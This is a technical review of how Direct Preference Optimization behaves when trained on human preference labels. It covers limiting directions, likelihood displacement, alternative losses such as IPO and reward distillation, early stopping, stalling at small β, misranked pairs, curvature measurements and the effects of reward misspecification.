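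The coefficient β scales all the feature vectors equally, so it does not affect the limiting direction. The reference model affects this direction only because training starts there and the feature vectors are gradients at that point.

To measure how concentrated the update is, Sasaki and Sato added up each pair's gradient weight over the whole run and computed the share held by the top 10% of 1,000 pairs. If the weight were spread evenly, that share would be 10%.

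| Model | After epoch 1 | Midway | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |

The number of support pairs can also be bounded from above. For 100 pairs from a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the bound was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium. The calculation works only if one direction raises all 100 margins in the linearised model, so the result confirms that this sample is separable. However, 100 pairs are an easy test for a model with 124 million parameters.

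The measurements fit the theory, but they do not show that a normal run gets near the limit. After one epoch the weights are still almost even. They would also concentrate if some pairs stayed hard because their labels conflicted with others. The theorem describes parameters that travel infinitely far, but it relies on a linear approximation that is reliable only near the start. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout training. Training also approaches the limit slowly. In the linearised model, a run ten times as long adds only about 2.3/β to the margin of a single pair.

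Whether the limit is a good policy depends on how the model shares parameters. Training a tabular policy on the single label for B over A raises B's logit and lowers A's by equal amounts, so B's probability tends to 1. The resulting policy is too extreme, but it concentrates on the best response.

The outcome is much worse in the bag-of-words model that Fisch and colleagues analyse, which draws each word independently from one distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has five equally likely words, and "the film is good" is preferred to "the film is bad". The three shared words cancel in the gradient, so training only raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad". After each logit changes by 3, the margin is 6 and the loss at β = 1 is 0.0025, but the probability of the preferred sentence has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007. The model now generates "good good good good" 57% of the time. Fisch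 and colleagues prove that probability generally moves towards strings of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Language models are far more complex, but likelihood displacement also occurs in them.

### Yang and colleagues' conditional equivalence

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model rather than the labels. Besides the condition discussed earlier, that the RLHF optimum must favour the preferred response, they define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose log-probability gap, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), is higher than the reference model's but still below zero. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because the gradient weakens as the gap approaches zero.

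By this definition, however, the RLHF optimum is also undesirable. In the earlier pair with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, the reference gap is −2.30 and the target's gap is −1.30, so the target lies inside the space. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases and describes this as the optimal trade-off. Finding a DPO-trained policy in the space is therefore not evidence that it has missed the target.

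The claim that the objectives differ rests on a proof that the target does not minimise the DPO loss when the condition fails. Yang and colleagues start from the target policy, tilt it slightly towards the preferred response, and compute the change in the loss as

log [ σ(Δr) / σ(Δr + 2βε) ], times the pair's frequency,

where Δr is the true difference in reward and ε is the size of the tilt. This is negative, so the tilted policy appears to be better. But the formula includes only labels that favour y_w. Under Bradley–Terry, a share σ(−Δr) of the labels goes the other way, and the tilt makes the loss on those worse.

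With Δr = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.050 on a label for the preferred response and rises by 0.150 on a label for the other response. These labels occur 73% and 27% of the time, so the expected loss rises by 0.004. For any Δr, the first-order effects cancel exactly and the loss is convex, so a tilt in either direction raises the loss and the target remains the minimiser.

The faulty step also doesn't use the condition it is supposed to depend on, because the formula contains Δr and β but not the reference gap. The same argument would therefore show that the target fails to minimise the loss even when the reference model is well aligned. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, for which Yang and colleagues use the full Bradley–Terry likelihood.

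The remaining part of the theorem is the problem of single labels, which arises with any reference model. An explanatory note in the appendix contrasts DPO's infinite gap with RLHF's finite one, but it uses finite labels for DPO and the true reward for RLHF.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure gives some indication of how often the shared target ranks pairs wrongly, but it depends on the units of reward. The target's log-probability gap exceeded the reference model's by Δr/β, which averaged 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time at that difference, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7. If they were normally distributed, a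 reward difference of 2 for every pair would reduce the violations to about 30%. Length also contributes to these gaps, since a longer response usually has a lower total probability.

Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a positive amount from β · margin inside the loss, so that training pushes harder on each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% against DPO's 25.1%. The difference was larger when they first fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses, with CPO scoring 24.3% to 27.6% and DPO 15.5% to 17.2%. These results are good evidence that a poor reference model hurts DPO and that a more aggressive target helps, but they are not evidence about whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum. On a pair with one label, CPO's loss still keeps falling as the margin grows.

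### Losses with a finite minimum

The most direct remedy is a loss that rises again when the margin gets too large. Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces log(q / (1 − q)) with q itself and leads to a squared loss for each labelled pair:

(margin − 1/(2β))².

The minimum is now finite, and β again controls how far the policy is from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the quadratic term discourages large deviations from the reference model's log-ratios, and that the minimiser of DPO's empirical loss lacks this property.

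IPO achieves this by changing the target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that every pair gets the same target margin, which amplifies pairs with a small difference in quality and damps those with a large one. Fisch and colleagues found that adding evidence for a preference can reduce its margin. Suppose β = 1 and the labels are B over A and A over C. IPO fits both exactly, with margins of 0.5 each, so B's margin over C is 1. Adding a label for B over C reduces that margin to 0.67.

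Soft labels keep the logistic loss but replace each hard preference label with the probability that one response is preferred over the other. If that probability is correct, training on soft labels recovers the population loss and its minimum. Assuming a 10% chance of error for every label is easier, and it caps the margin at 2.2/β for every pair with one label. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also describes robust DPO, a variant for noisy or uncertain preferences.

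Fisch and colleagues favour reward distillation. They first train an explicit reward model and then fit the policy's implicit reward differences to its scores with the squared loss

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · margin]².

If the pairs cover all responses, the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for that reward, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. The pairs don't need labels, so developers can add as many as they like.

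These are the margins of B over A that minimise each loss at β = 1, where the target's margin is 1.

| Loss | One label for B | Labels split 73% to 27% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 1.00 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| DPO with a 10% allowance for error | 2.20 | 0.78 |
| Reward distillation | the reward model's difference | the reward model's difference |

A finite margin does not constrain responses outside the data, so IPO and distillation on a fixed set of pairs have the same flat directions as DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that after preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness data, both DPO and IPO models did significantly worse on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics, a symptom of weak regularisation. Its method adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, which reduced these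 losses in performance.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a similar penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large when the policy gives little probability to text that the reference model writes. In the example where raters never see C, adding this penalty to the DPO loss with a small weight selects the minimiser that leaves C at exactly 1/3. This rules out the policy that puts 99% on C, but the penalty provides no evidence that C is the worst answer.

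In experiments on summarisation, Fisch and colleagues built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. All the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO when shorter summaries won at least half the time, and distillation from a single reward model did best when longer ones won more than 60%. DPO with only the KL penalty did no better than distillation, even though it too has a finite minimum, so much of the gain seems to come from the information in the reward model. The gap was small on a helpfulness dataset without an artificial bias, where the best distillation method won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model and plain DPO won 64.2%.

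### Early stopping

Plain DPO performs as well as it does because nobody trains it to the minimum of its loss. In their summarisation experiments, Fisch and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, about five passes through the data, and used a validation set to select the model.

In the running example, stopping training at the right time recovers the target policy. A tabular policy is trained with β = 1 on three single labels, B over A, B over C and A over C. By symmetry, A's logit stays fixed while B's rises and C's falls at the same rate. When B's and C's logits have each moved by 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, which is exactly the target. The average loss is then 0.25 and still falling, so it doesn't show that the policy has reached the target, and further training moves the policy towards putting all its probability on B.

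The policy also reaches the target exactly only because the rewards happen to be evenly spaced. If B's reward were 3 instead of 2, the most likely labels would be the same three, so the policy would follow the same path but miss the target at every step. Stopping early limits how far the policy moves, but it cannot recover preference strengths that are missing from the labels. A validation set can identify a useful stopping point, but this does not show that the policy there is close to the RLHF optimum.

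Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity all restrict the policies that training can reach, and within a restricted set the DPO minimiser and the RLHF optimum can differ. They tested this with three responses by adding the same weight penalty to both objectives. The two solutions agreed closely without the penalty and moved far apart as the penalty increased. They conclude that DPO should be judged by how its loss behaves under such constraints, since the derivation no longer guarantees that the two solutions match.

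### Whether explicit reward models overfit in the same way

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so a flexible reward model with one label per pair also has its minimum at infinity. In the tabular case, if the reward model has one free score per response, starts with every score at zero, and is trained on the same labels, the optimal RLHF policy for those scores follows the same path as the policy that DPO trains directly, though at a different speed. With either method, the labels provide no information about responses that raters never compared.

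RLHF and DPO differ in practice because RLHF fixes the reward before it optimises the policy. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) cites Azar and colleagues for the view that an underfitted reward function is crucial to RLHF's regularisation. If developers stop training the reward model early, its scores are moderate, and the RLHF objective has a finite optimum however long reinforcement learning runs. In DPO, every additional training step changes the policy and the implicit reward together.

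Fisch and colleagues argue that any real-valued reward model avoids the degenerate solutions, because finite scores never imply a preference probability of exactly 0 or 1. That property doesn't distinguish reward models from DPO, since a softmax policy with finite logits also gives every response some probability. The protection comes from freezing the reward model's scores while they are still moderate, and from a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. A developer who trained the reward model until it fitted every label with near certainty would lose the protection of moderate scores, and could inflate the rewards as much as DPO does.

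## The case that training stalls short of the minimum

With one label per pair, the DPO loss has its minimum at infinity, so every real run ends short of it. Training stalls in a stronger sense if the gradient becomes too weak to move the policy while the policy is still far from where it should be. Kruzhilov derives a stopping point from the factor β in the gradient, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues describe a related obstacle in pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. In both accounts the gradient is small but not zero, so the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of the run determine how far the policy gets.

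### A stopping rule for one pair

Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once the size of its loss derivative, β · σ(−β · margin), falls to a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that makes a small gradient ineffective: noise from random batches, a decaying learning rate and the end of the run. Since σ(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z), the condition rearranges to

stopping margin = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

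At the start of training the margin is zero and the derivative has its largest size, β/2. If β is at most 2τ, this derivative is already within the tolerance and the pair never moves. This range of β is the dead zone. Above 2τ, a larger β strengthens the first push but also makes the pair saturate at a smaller margin. Setting the derivative of the formula for the stopping margin with respect to β to zero, and writing v for β/τ − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v, whose only solution is v ≈ 3.59. The stopping margin is therefore largest at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it equals about 0.28/τ, and beyond that it declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

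The table shows the formula's results for τ = 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of experiments, alongside the measurements from those experiments. Margins are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

| β | Stopping margin | Win probability it implies | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 28 | 0.35 |
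| 0.002 | 424 | 0.70 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 0.80 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 399 | 0.88 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 0.94 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 0.985 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.997 | 15 | 0.02 |

The third column gives the implied win probability, σ(β · margin), which equals 1 − τ/β. It matters more for convergence than the margin does, because win probabilities define the target policy. If a share p of raters prefer one response and the labels occur in that proportion, the pair's average derivative has size β · |p − σ(β · margin)|. The same rule then stops training on the pair when the implied win probability is within τ/β of p.

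In this model, stalling is a problem only when β is very small. At β = 0.1 the permitted error is 0.6 percentage points, which hardly matters. At β = 0.01 it is 6 points, so a pair with p = 0.73 stops at a margin of 71 instead of the target of 100. At β = 0.002 it is 30 points, more than the distance from 0.50 to 0.73, so the pair's margin stays at zero.

### The sweep on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels published by Nvidia. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 24 pairs and six epochs. They also used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The main comparison covered four values of β with five random seeds each. A denser sweep covered 14 values between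 0.0005 and 0.3, mostly with two to five seeds each.

The first gradients were almost exactly proportional to β, which matches the formula for the gradient. Their mean size per parameter was 0.0000041 at β = 0.0005 and 0.0000164 at β = 0.002, and the ratio of gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

As β increased from 0.002 to 0.01, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.83 per token to a peak of about 1.0 between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, then fell to 0.54. β is usually understood as a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a smaller value should always allow more divergence. The location of the peak gives τ ≈ 0.00060, and a fit to the whole curve gives 0.00064. Kruzhilov treats the agreement as a consistency check because both estimates come from the same sweep.

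The formula matches the shape of the curve better than its height. Measured mean margins were about a quarter to a third of the predicted ones over most of the range, and the fit includes a free scale factor to correct for this. Part of the discrepancy is expected, because the formula describes a single pair and margins varied widely across the held-out pairs.

Pairs also moved in the dead zone, where the formula predicts no movement. At β = 0.0005, the mean margin reached 16 nats, slightly more than at β = 0.2. Noise alone wouldn't stop a pair from moving, because a steady drift adds up over many steps faster than random fluctuations do.

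A run of fixed length produces a peak even without a tolerance. Suppose that the step size stays constant and that the margin always responds equally strongly to a change in the parameters. If z = β · margin, the end of the run then satisfies

z + e^z − 1 = β² · H,

where H combines the number of steps, the learning rate and the strength of that response. For small β, the margin is about βH/2 and rises with β. For large β, it is about log(β²H)/β and falls. The peak lies exactly at z = 2. With its peak placed where Kruzhilov found it, this model predicts that the margin at β = 0.0005 should be 37% of the maximum. The measured figure was 11%, and the tolerance model predicts zero.

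The stall seems to be something between a complete stop and a slow start. Kruzhilov observed that the margin can become more sensitive to the parameters as the policy moves, which would delay slow runs further. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, gradients surged late in SGD runs with small β, so such a run would have looked stuck if stopped early. A run with β = 0.001 ended with a substantially better ranking of held-out pairs than an earlier run with β = 0.01.

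The loss curve doesn't show which runs have stalled. The loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so two runs can have the same loss and very different policies. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses rated by GPT-4, Kruzhilov trained one run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. After six epochs the validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. In the first run, the loss fell only from 0.5216 to 0.5210 over the last two epochs, while KL divergence rose by another 15%.

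### How far AdamW masks the effect

Most DPO training uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Multiplying every gradient by β changes both quantities equally, so β cancels. The cancellation is incomplete only because AdamW adds a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Writing the gradient as β · h, Kruzhilov obtains

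update = −(learning rate) · average of h / (typical size of h + ε/β).

The update is halved when β equals ε divided by the typical size of h. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this value of β was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback at the start of training and fell to 4 × 10⁻⁸ by the end. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model of a different design, it started at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common settings of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, are at least about 900 times larger than any of these values.

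In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.693 for every β up to 0.000001. The model learned clearly at β = 0.001, a value at which training stalled in the SGD sweep. Training can therefore stall when β is too small, but typical DPO runs use values far above that range.

Dividing the loss by β has a similar effect under SGD. The minimiser stays the same, the initial derivative is 1/2 for every β, and the stopping margin becomes (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ), which has no dead zone or peak as β varies. Dividing the learning rate by β in ordinary DPO gives the same updates. Kruzhilov compared the two versions with matched learning rates over eight seeds on HelpSteer3 and detected no significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

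Neither remedy removes saturation, which comes from the factor σ(−β · margin). *LSC-DPO* (2026) notes that this factor scales the loss's curvature as well as its gradient, so a pair with a large margin lies on a nearly flat part of the loss. AdamW can enlarge a batch's combined step, but it doesn't restore a saturated pair's share of that step.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Saturation has a more awkward consequence when the reference model favours the rejected response. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly once its margin reaches c, since only then has the change made up for the initial deficit. Chen and colleagues substitute this margin into the loss and conclude that the ranking is correct if and only if

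loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc) = log(1 + e^(−βc)).

For a reference gap of 20 nats and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. The table gives other cases at the same β.

| Reference gap c | Loss needed to flip the pair | Pair's weight at that point, relative to the start | Share of raters at which the target flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 90% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% | 73% |
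| 20 | 0.127 | 24% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 99.3% |

Yang and colleagues' measurements showed that gaps of this size are common. The gaps arise because small differences per token add up over a long response. Chen and colleagues observed that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones, and that the preferred response in an easy pair was usually unambiguously better.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the weakening gradient on such pairs "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 3 nats lower than the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1 nat. The margin is therefore 2, and the pair's weight has fallen to σ(−2) = 0.12, although the model is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as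 the preferred one.

The weight is low because the implicit reward already implies an 88% chance that the preferred response wins. If 88% of raters prefer that response, the policy has reached its target and should stop there. The gradient has weakened too early only if more than 88% of raters prefer it, or if the developer wants the correct ranking regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

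To get the ranking right, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces the reference model's log-probability gap with zero whenever the reference model favours the rejected response. In the example, this raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.73. If 88% of raters agree on the preferred response, the population loss for DPO reaches its minimum when that response is 1 nat behind the rejected one in log-probability, and the HyPO loss when it is about 2 nats ahead. HyPO therefore changes the optimum rather than only speeding up the approach to it. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on benchmarks that compare answers, which is good evidence for HyPO's optimum but not evidence that DPO had failed to reach its own.

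Losses with a finite minimum can leave the same pairs misranked. Chen and colleagues show that IPO, whose target margin is 1/(2β), misranks a pair even at zero loss if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that margin. At β = 0.1, the margin is 5 nats.

### How often training flips a pair

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with three seeds each and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs to count flips. For Pythia, they report that fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had flipped to the correct order by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss still fell steadily, mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already correct. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

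A simple explanation for this is that most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, when each pair had contributed to only one update. Further training flipped more pairs, so the gradient had not vanished, but overfitting made the earlier checkpoint preferable. The small-β dead zone can't be the cause, because these runs used RMSProp, which also rescales gradients, and because the tolerance from the HelpSteer3 sweep would allow a margin of 51 nats at β = 0.1, enough to flip a gap of 20.

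Chen and colleagues also measured the ranking accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models released by other groups, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, before and after DPO. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.1% for Tulu 2 and from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr. On the validation pairs of Alpaca Farm, a collection of instructions with several human ratings per pair, it went from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2 and from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised these figures to between 50% and 55%, but DPO still made little difference.

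Accuracies were typically below 60% across the datasets. The clearest exception was a synthetic dataset on which Zephyr scored 79.6%, but its supervised version had already scored 78.9%. The UltraFeedback accuracies, between 1% and 4%, are not comparable because a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves 4.2% of the time.

Chen and colleagues note that the training data for many of the released models are undocumented, so it is unclear which of these pairs, if any, the models were trained on. If a model misranks a pair it never trained on, it has failed to generalise, which is little evidence about whether optimisation stalled. The flip counts are better evidence of whether it stalled because they come from training pairs.

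Evidence from newer models is less direct. Yuan and colleagues found that even the best of three reference models based on Llama 3 8B misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs, but they counted errors before DPO, not flips. Kruzhilov's sweep includes a measure of the errors left after training, the average of log(1 + e^(−gap)) on held-out pairs, where the gap is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. A badly misranked pair contributes roughly its deficit, while a clearly correct one contributes almost nothing. The average was 13.9 at β = 0.0005, where the policy had barely moved, and never fell below 9.9 at any β. Large ranking errors therefore remained in a 2025 model even when the mean margin had grown by 152 nats.

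Flipping more pairs to the correct ranking wouldn't necessarily improve the policy's answers. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 responses from Pythia checkpoints and had GPT-4 judge them. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They saw a similar pattern when they scaled the reference term in the loss, with the two measures moving together when the reference model had a strong influence.

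### The gap to the idealised accuracy

The target policy itself leaves many pairs unflipped (see the last column of the table of reference gaps), so even perfect training could produce low ranking accuracy.

Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply by comparing the models with an idealised ranking accuracy rather than with 100%. They compute it from the formula for the target's odds, in which β and the share α of raters who chose the preferred response determine how far the reference odds shift. It is the share of pairs for which the target's odds exceed one, so pairs that the target itself would misrank reduce this accuracy. They used Alpaca Farm because it has four votes per pair, and tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10 because the developers' settings were not always known.

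| Model | Accuracy, whole response | Median idealised accuracy | Accuracy, length-normalised | Median idealised accuracy, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfalls range from 19 to 59 percentage points. If the idealised figures were right, imperfect training or poor generalisation would account for far more errors than the target does. But there are three reasons to think those figures are too high.

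Four votes give a crude estimate of α. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the minority share to 0.001, which implies that about 99.9% of raters would agree. But four raters would all choose the preferred response 28% of the time even if only 73% of raters favored it. At β = 0.1, a share of 99.9% lets the target overcome a reference gap of 69 nats. Assuming that every share was equally likely beforehand gives a more cautious estimate of 83%, which lets the target overcome a gap of only 16 nats.

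The length-normalised figures have a different flaw, which is that Chen and colleagues apply the same multiplier to a per-token average. The formula for the target's odds applies to the probability of a whole response, which the DPO loss uses, and reference gaps are much smaller per token. A change of 11 nats over a 200-token response is only 0.055 nats per token, so the calculation greatly overstates how many pairs the target would flip.

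The whole-response figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, a unanimous vote only doubles the reference odds, and a three-to-one vote multiplies them by 1.12. Zephyr's supervised version ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly, and its lowest idealised accuracy, which has to be the one at β = 10, is 90%. For the formula to produce that increase, more than four fifths of the misranked pairs would need a gap in reference log-probability below 0.7 nats, which is very small for complete responses.

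Zephyr and Tulu 2 probably still fell short of their targets. At β = 0.1, a true preference of three to one should reverse the ranking of any pair that the reference model misranks by less than 11 nats, but DPO changed the two models' accuracy by less than one point. However, 19 to 59 points is not a reliable estimate of how far short they fell.

### Small gradients, saddle points and curvature

A stall could also mean that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its margin is never zero at a finite margin. The gradient can therefore be zero only if no small change in the parameters moves the margin, or if the contributions of different pairs cancel, as they do at the target in the running example. Neither Kruzhilov's tolerance nor the loss needed to flip a pair involves a stationary point.

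The concern of Feng and colleagues about saddle points rests on a plot of the gradient, not on experiments. They write the loss in terms of x₁ and x₂, the trained model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference model's. Its derivatives are

- with respect to x₁: −β · x₂^β / [x₁ · (x₁^β + x₂^β)]
- with respect to x₂: β · x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

Their plot sets both reference probabilities to 1, so x₁ and x₂ are the policy's own probabilities. With β = 0.1, the derivatives are −0.05 and 0.05 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but −5 and 5 when both are 0.01.

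This contrast comes from the choice of coordinates, since the same change in probability is a far larger relative change at 0.01 than at 1. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are −0.05 and 0.05 at both points, because they depend only on the margin. Two different responses also cannot both have probabilities close to 1, so training cannot reach that corner of the plot. The gradient field is therefore no reason to expect a plateau there.

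Measurements of curvature seem to offer more direct evidence. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has positive eigenvalues for directions in which the loss curves upwards and negative ones for directions in which it curves downwards. It is called indefinite if it has both. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, estimated the extreme eigenvalues for models trained with DPO, with SimPO (a variant that has no reference model) and with their own method, GAPO. They used 1,000 training samples and only the parameters of the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token.

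| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | −81.4 |

The negative eigenvalues show that the measured losses are not convex in the network's parameters, unlike the DPO loss for a tabular policy. This holds even though only the final layer was probed, because any direction in which the loss on a batch curves downwards within that layer is also a direction in the full parameter space.

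A saddle point must have a zero gradient, so an indefinite Hessian alone does not show that training has reached one. The function x² − y² has the same indefinite Hessian everywhere, but its gradient is zero only at the origin. At x = 1 and y = 1 the slope is steep, and gradient descent keeps moving. Cho and colleagues describe mixed curvature as characteristic of saddle points, but they give no gradient size for these models and present the analysis as auxiliary evidence. By contrast, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) used both a small gradient and many negative eigenvalues to identify a saddle point in a study of image classifiers.

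Negative curvature is in fact what one would expect at every stage of DPO. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss on one pair is

β² · σ(z) · σ(−z) · ∇m ∇mᵀ − β · σ(−z) · ∇²m,

where m is the margin and z = β · m. The first term never curves downwards. The second contains the curvature of the margin itself, which is a difference between two log-probabilities. In the final layer each log-probability is a concave function of the weights, so their difference generally curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The second term is already present at the first step, when z = 0 and the pair's weight is still β/2. An indefinite Hessian is therefore compatible with a run that has only just begun.

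Mixed curvature also occurs outside preference training. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) found both strongly positive and strongly negative curvature in Qwen3-8B on a standard sentiment-classification task.

The value of −143 may also exaggerate the negative curvature of the full loss, because Cho and colleagues averaged the eigenvalues of separate batches. When the losses are averaged first, positive curvature in one batch can cancel negative curvature in another, so the smallest eigenvalue of the combined Hessian can't be lower than that average and may be much closer to zero.

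The size of the gradient is more informative, and the available measurements suggest that training does not reach a stationary point. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, gradient norms rose during training at all four values of β in the main comparison, because the margin became more sensitive to the parameters and this outweighed saturation. Random batches can produce sizeable gradients even where the average gradient is zero, so a decisive test would average the gradient over the whole training set at the end of a run.

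## The case that DPO settles on the wrong policy because the model cannot express the reward

With unlimited labels for every pair, full coverage and a perfect optimiser, training would reach the minimum of the population loss. Gopalan and colleagues argue that this minimum can still be the wrong policy if the model cannot express the true reward. DPO then settles on a compromise that depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

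### DPO as a weighted projection

Suppose raters compare pair i nᵢ times, the true win probability is pᵢ and the policy implies qᵢ. The population loss is then

sum over pairs of nᵢ · [ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + H(pᵢ) ],

where KL(p ‖ q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures the mismatch between the two probabilities. The entropy H(pᵢ) reflects disagreement among raters, which no policy can change. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the implicit reward whose win probabilities come closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its count.

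Gopalan and colleagues treat a reward function as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards that a model can express form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. If the surface contains no equivalent of the true reward, the projection depends on how often each pair of responses is compared in the data, even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. For a tabular policy, the surface always contains an equivalent, so these counts don't matter.

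### Preference reversal with unlimited clean data

In the running example, the one-parameter policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. With β = 1, the difference in implicit reward is 2θ between A and B, θ between A and C, and −θ between B and C. Data on A and B alone would give θ = −0.5, which conflicts with both the 1 that fits A and C and the −2 that fits B and C. With all three pairs in the data, the loss is lowest where

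2 · n_AB · [σ(2θ) − 0.27] + n_AC · [σ(θ) − 0.73] + n_BC · [σ(θ) − 0.12] = 0.

RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead maximise the KL-regularised true reward over the same one-parameter policies. Its solution satisfies θ = Cov(s, r) / (β · Var(s)), where s is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The covariance and variance are taken over the policy's own responses. The counts don't appear in this condition.

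| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, ten A–C comparisons for each of the others | 0.40 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.316 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Best one-parameter policy | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Unrestricted target | none | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

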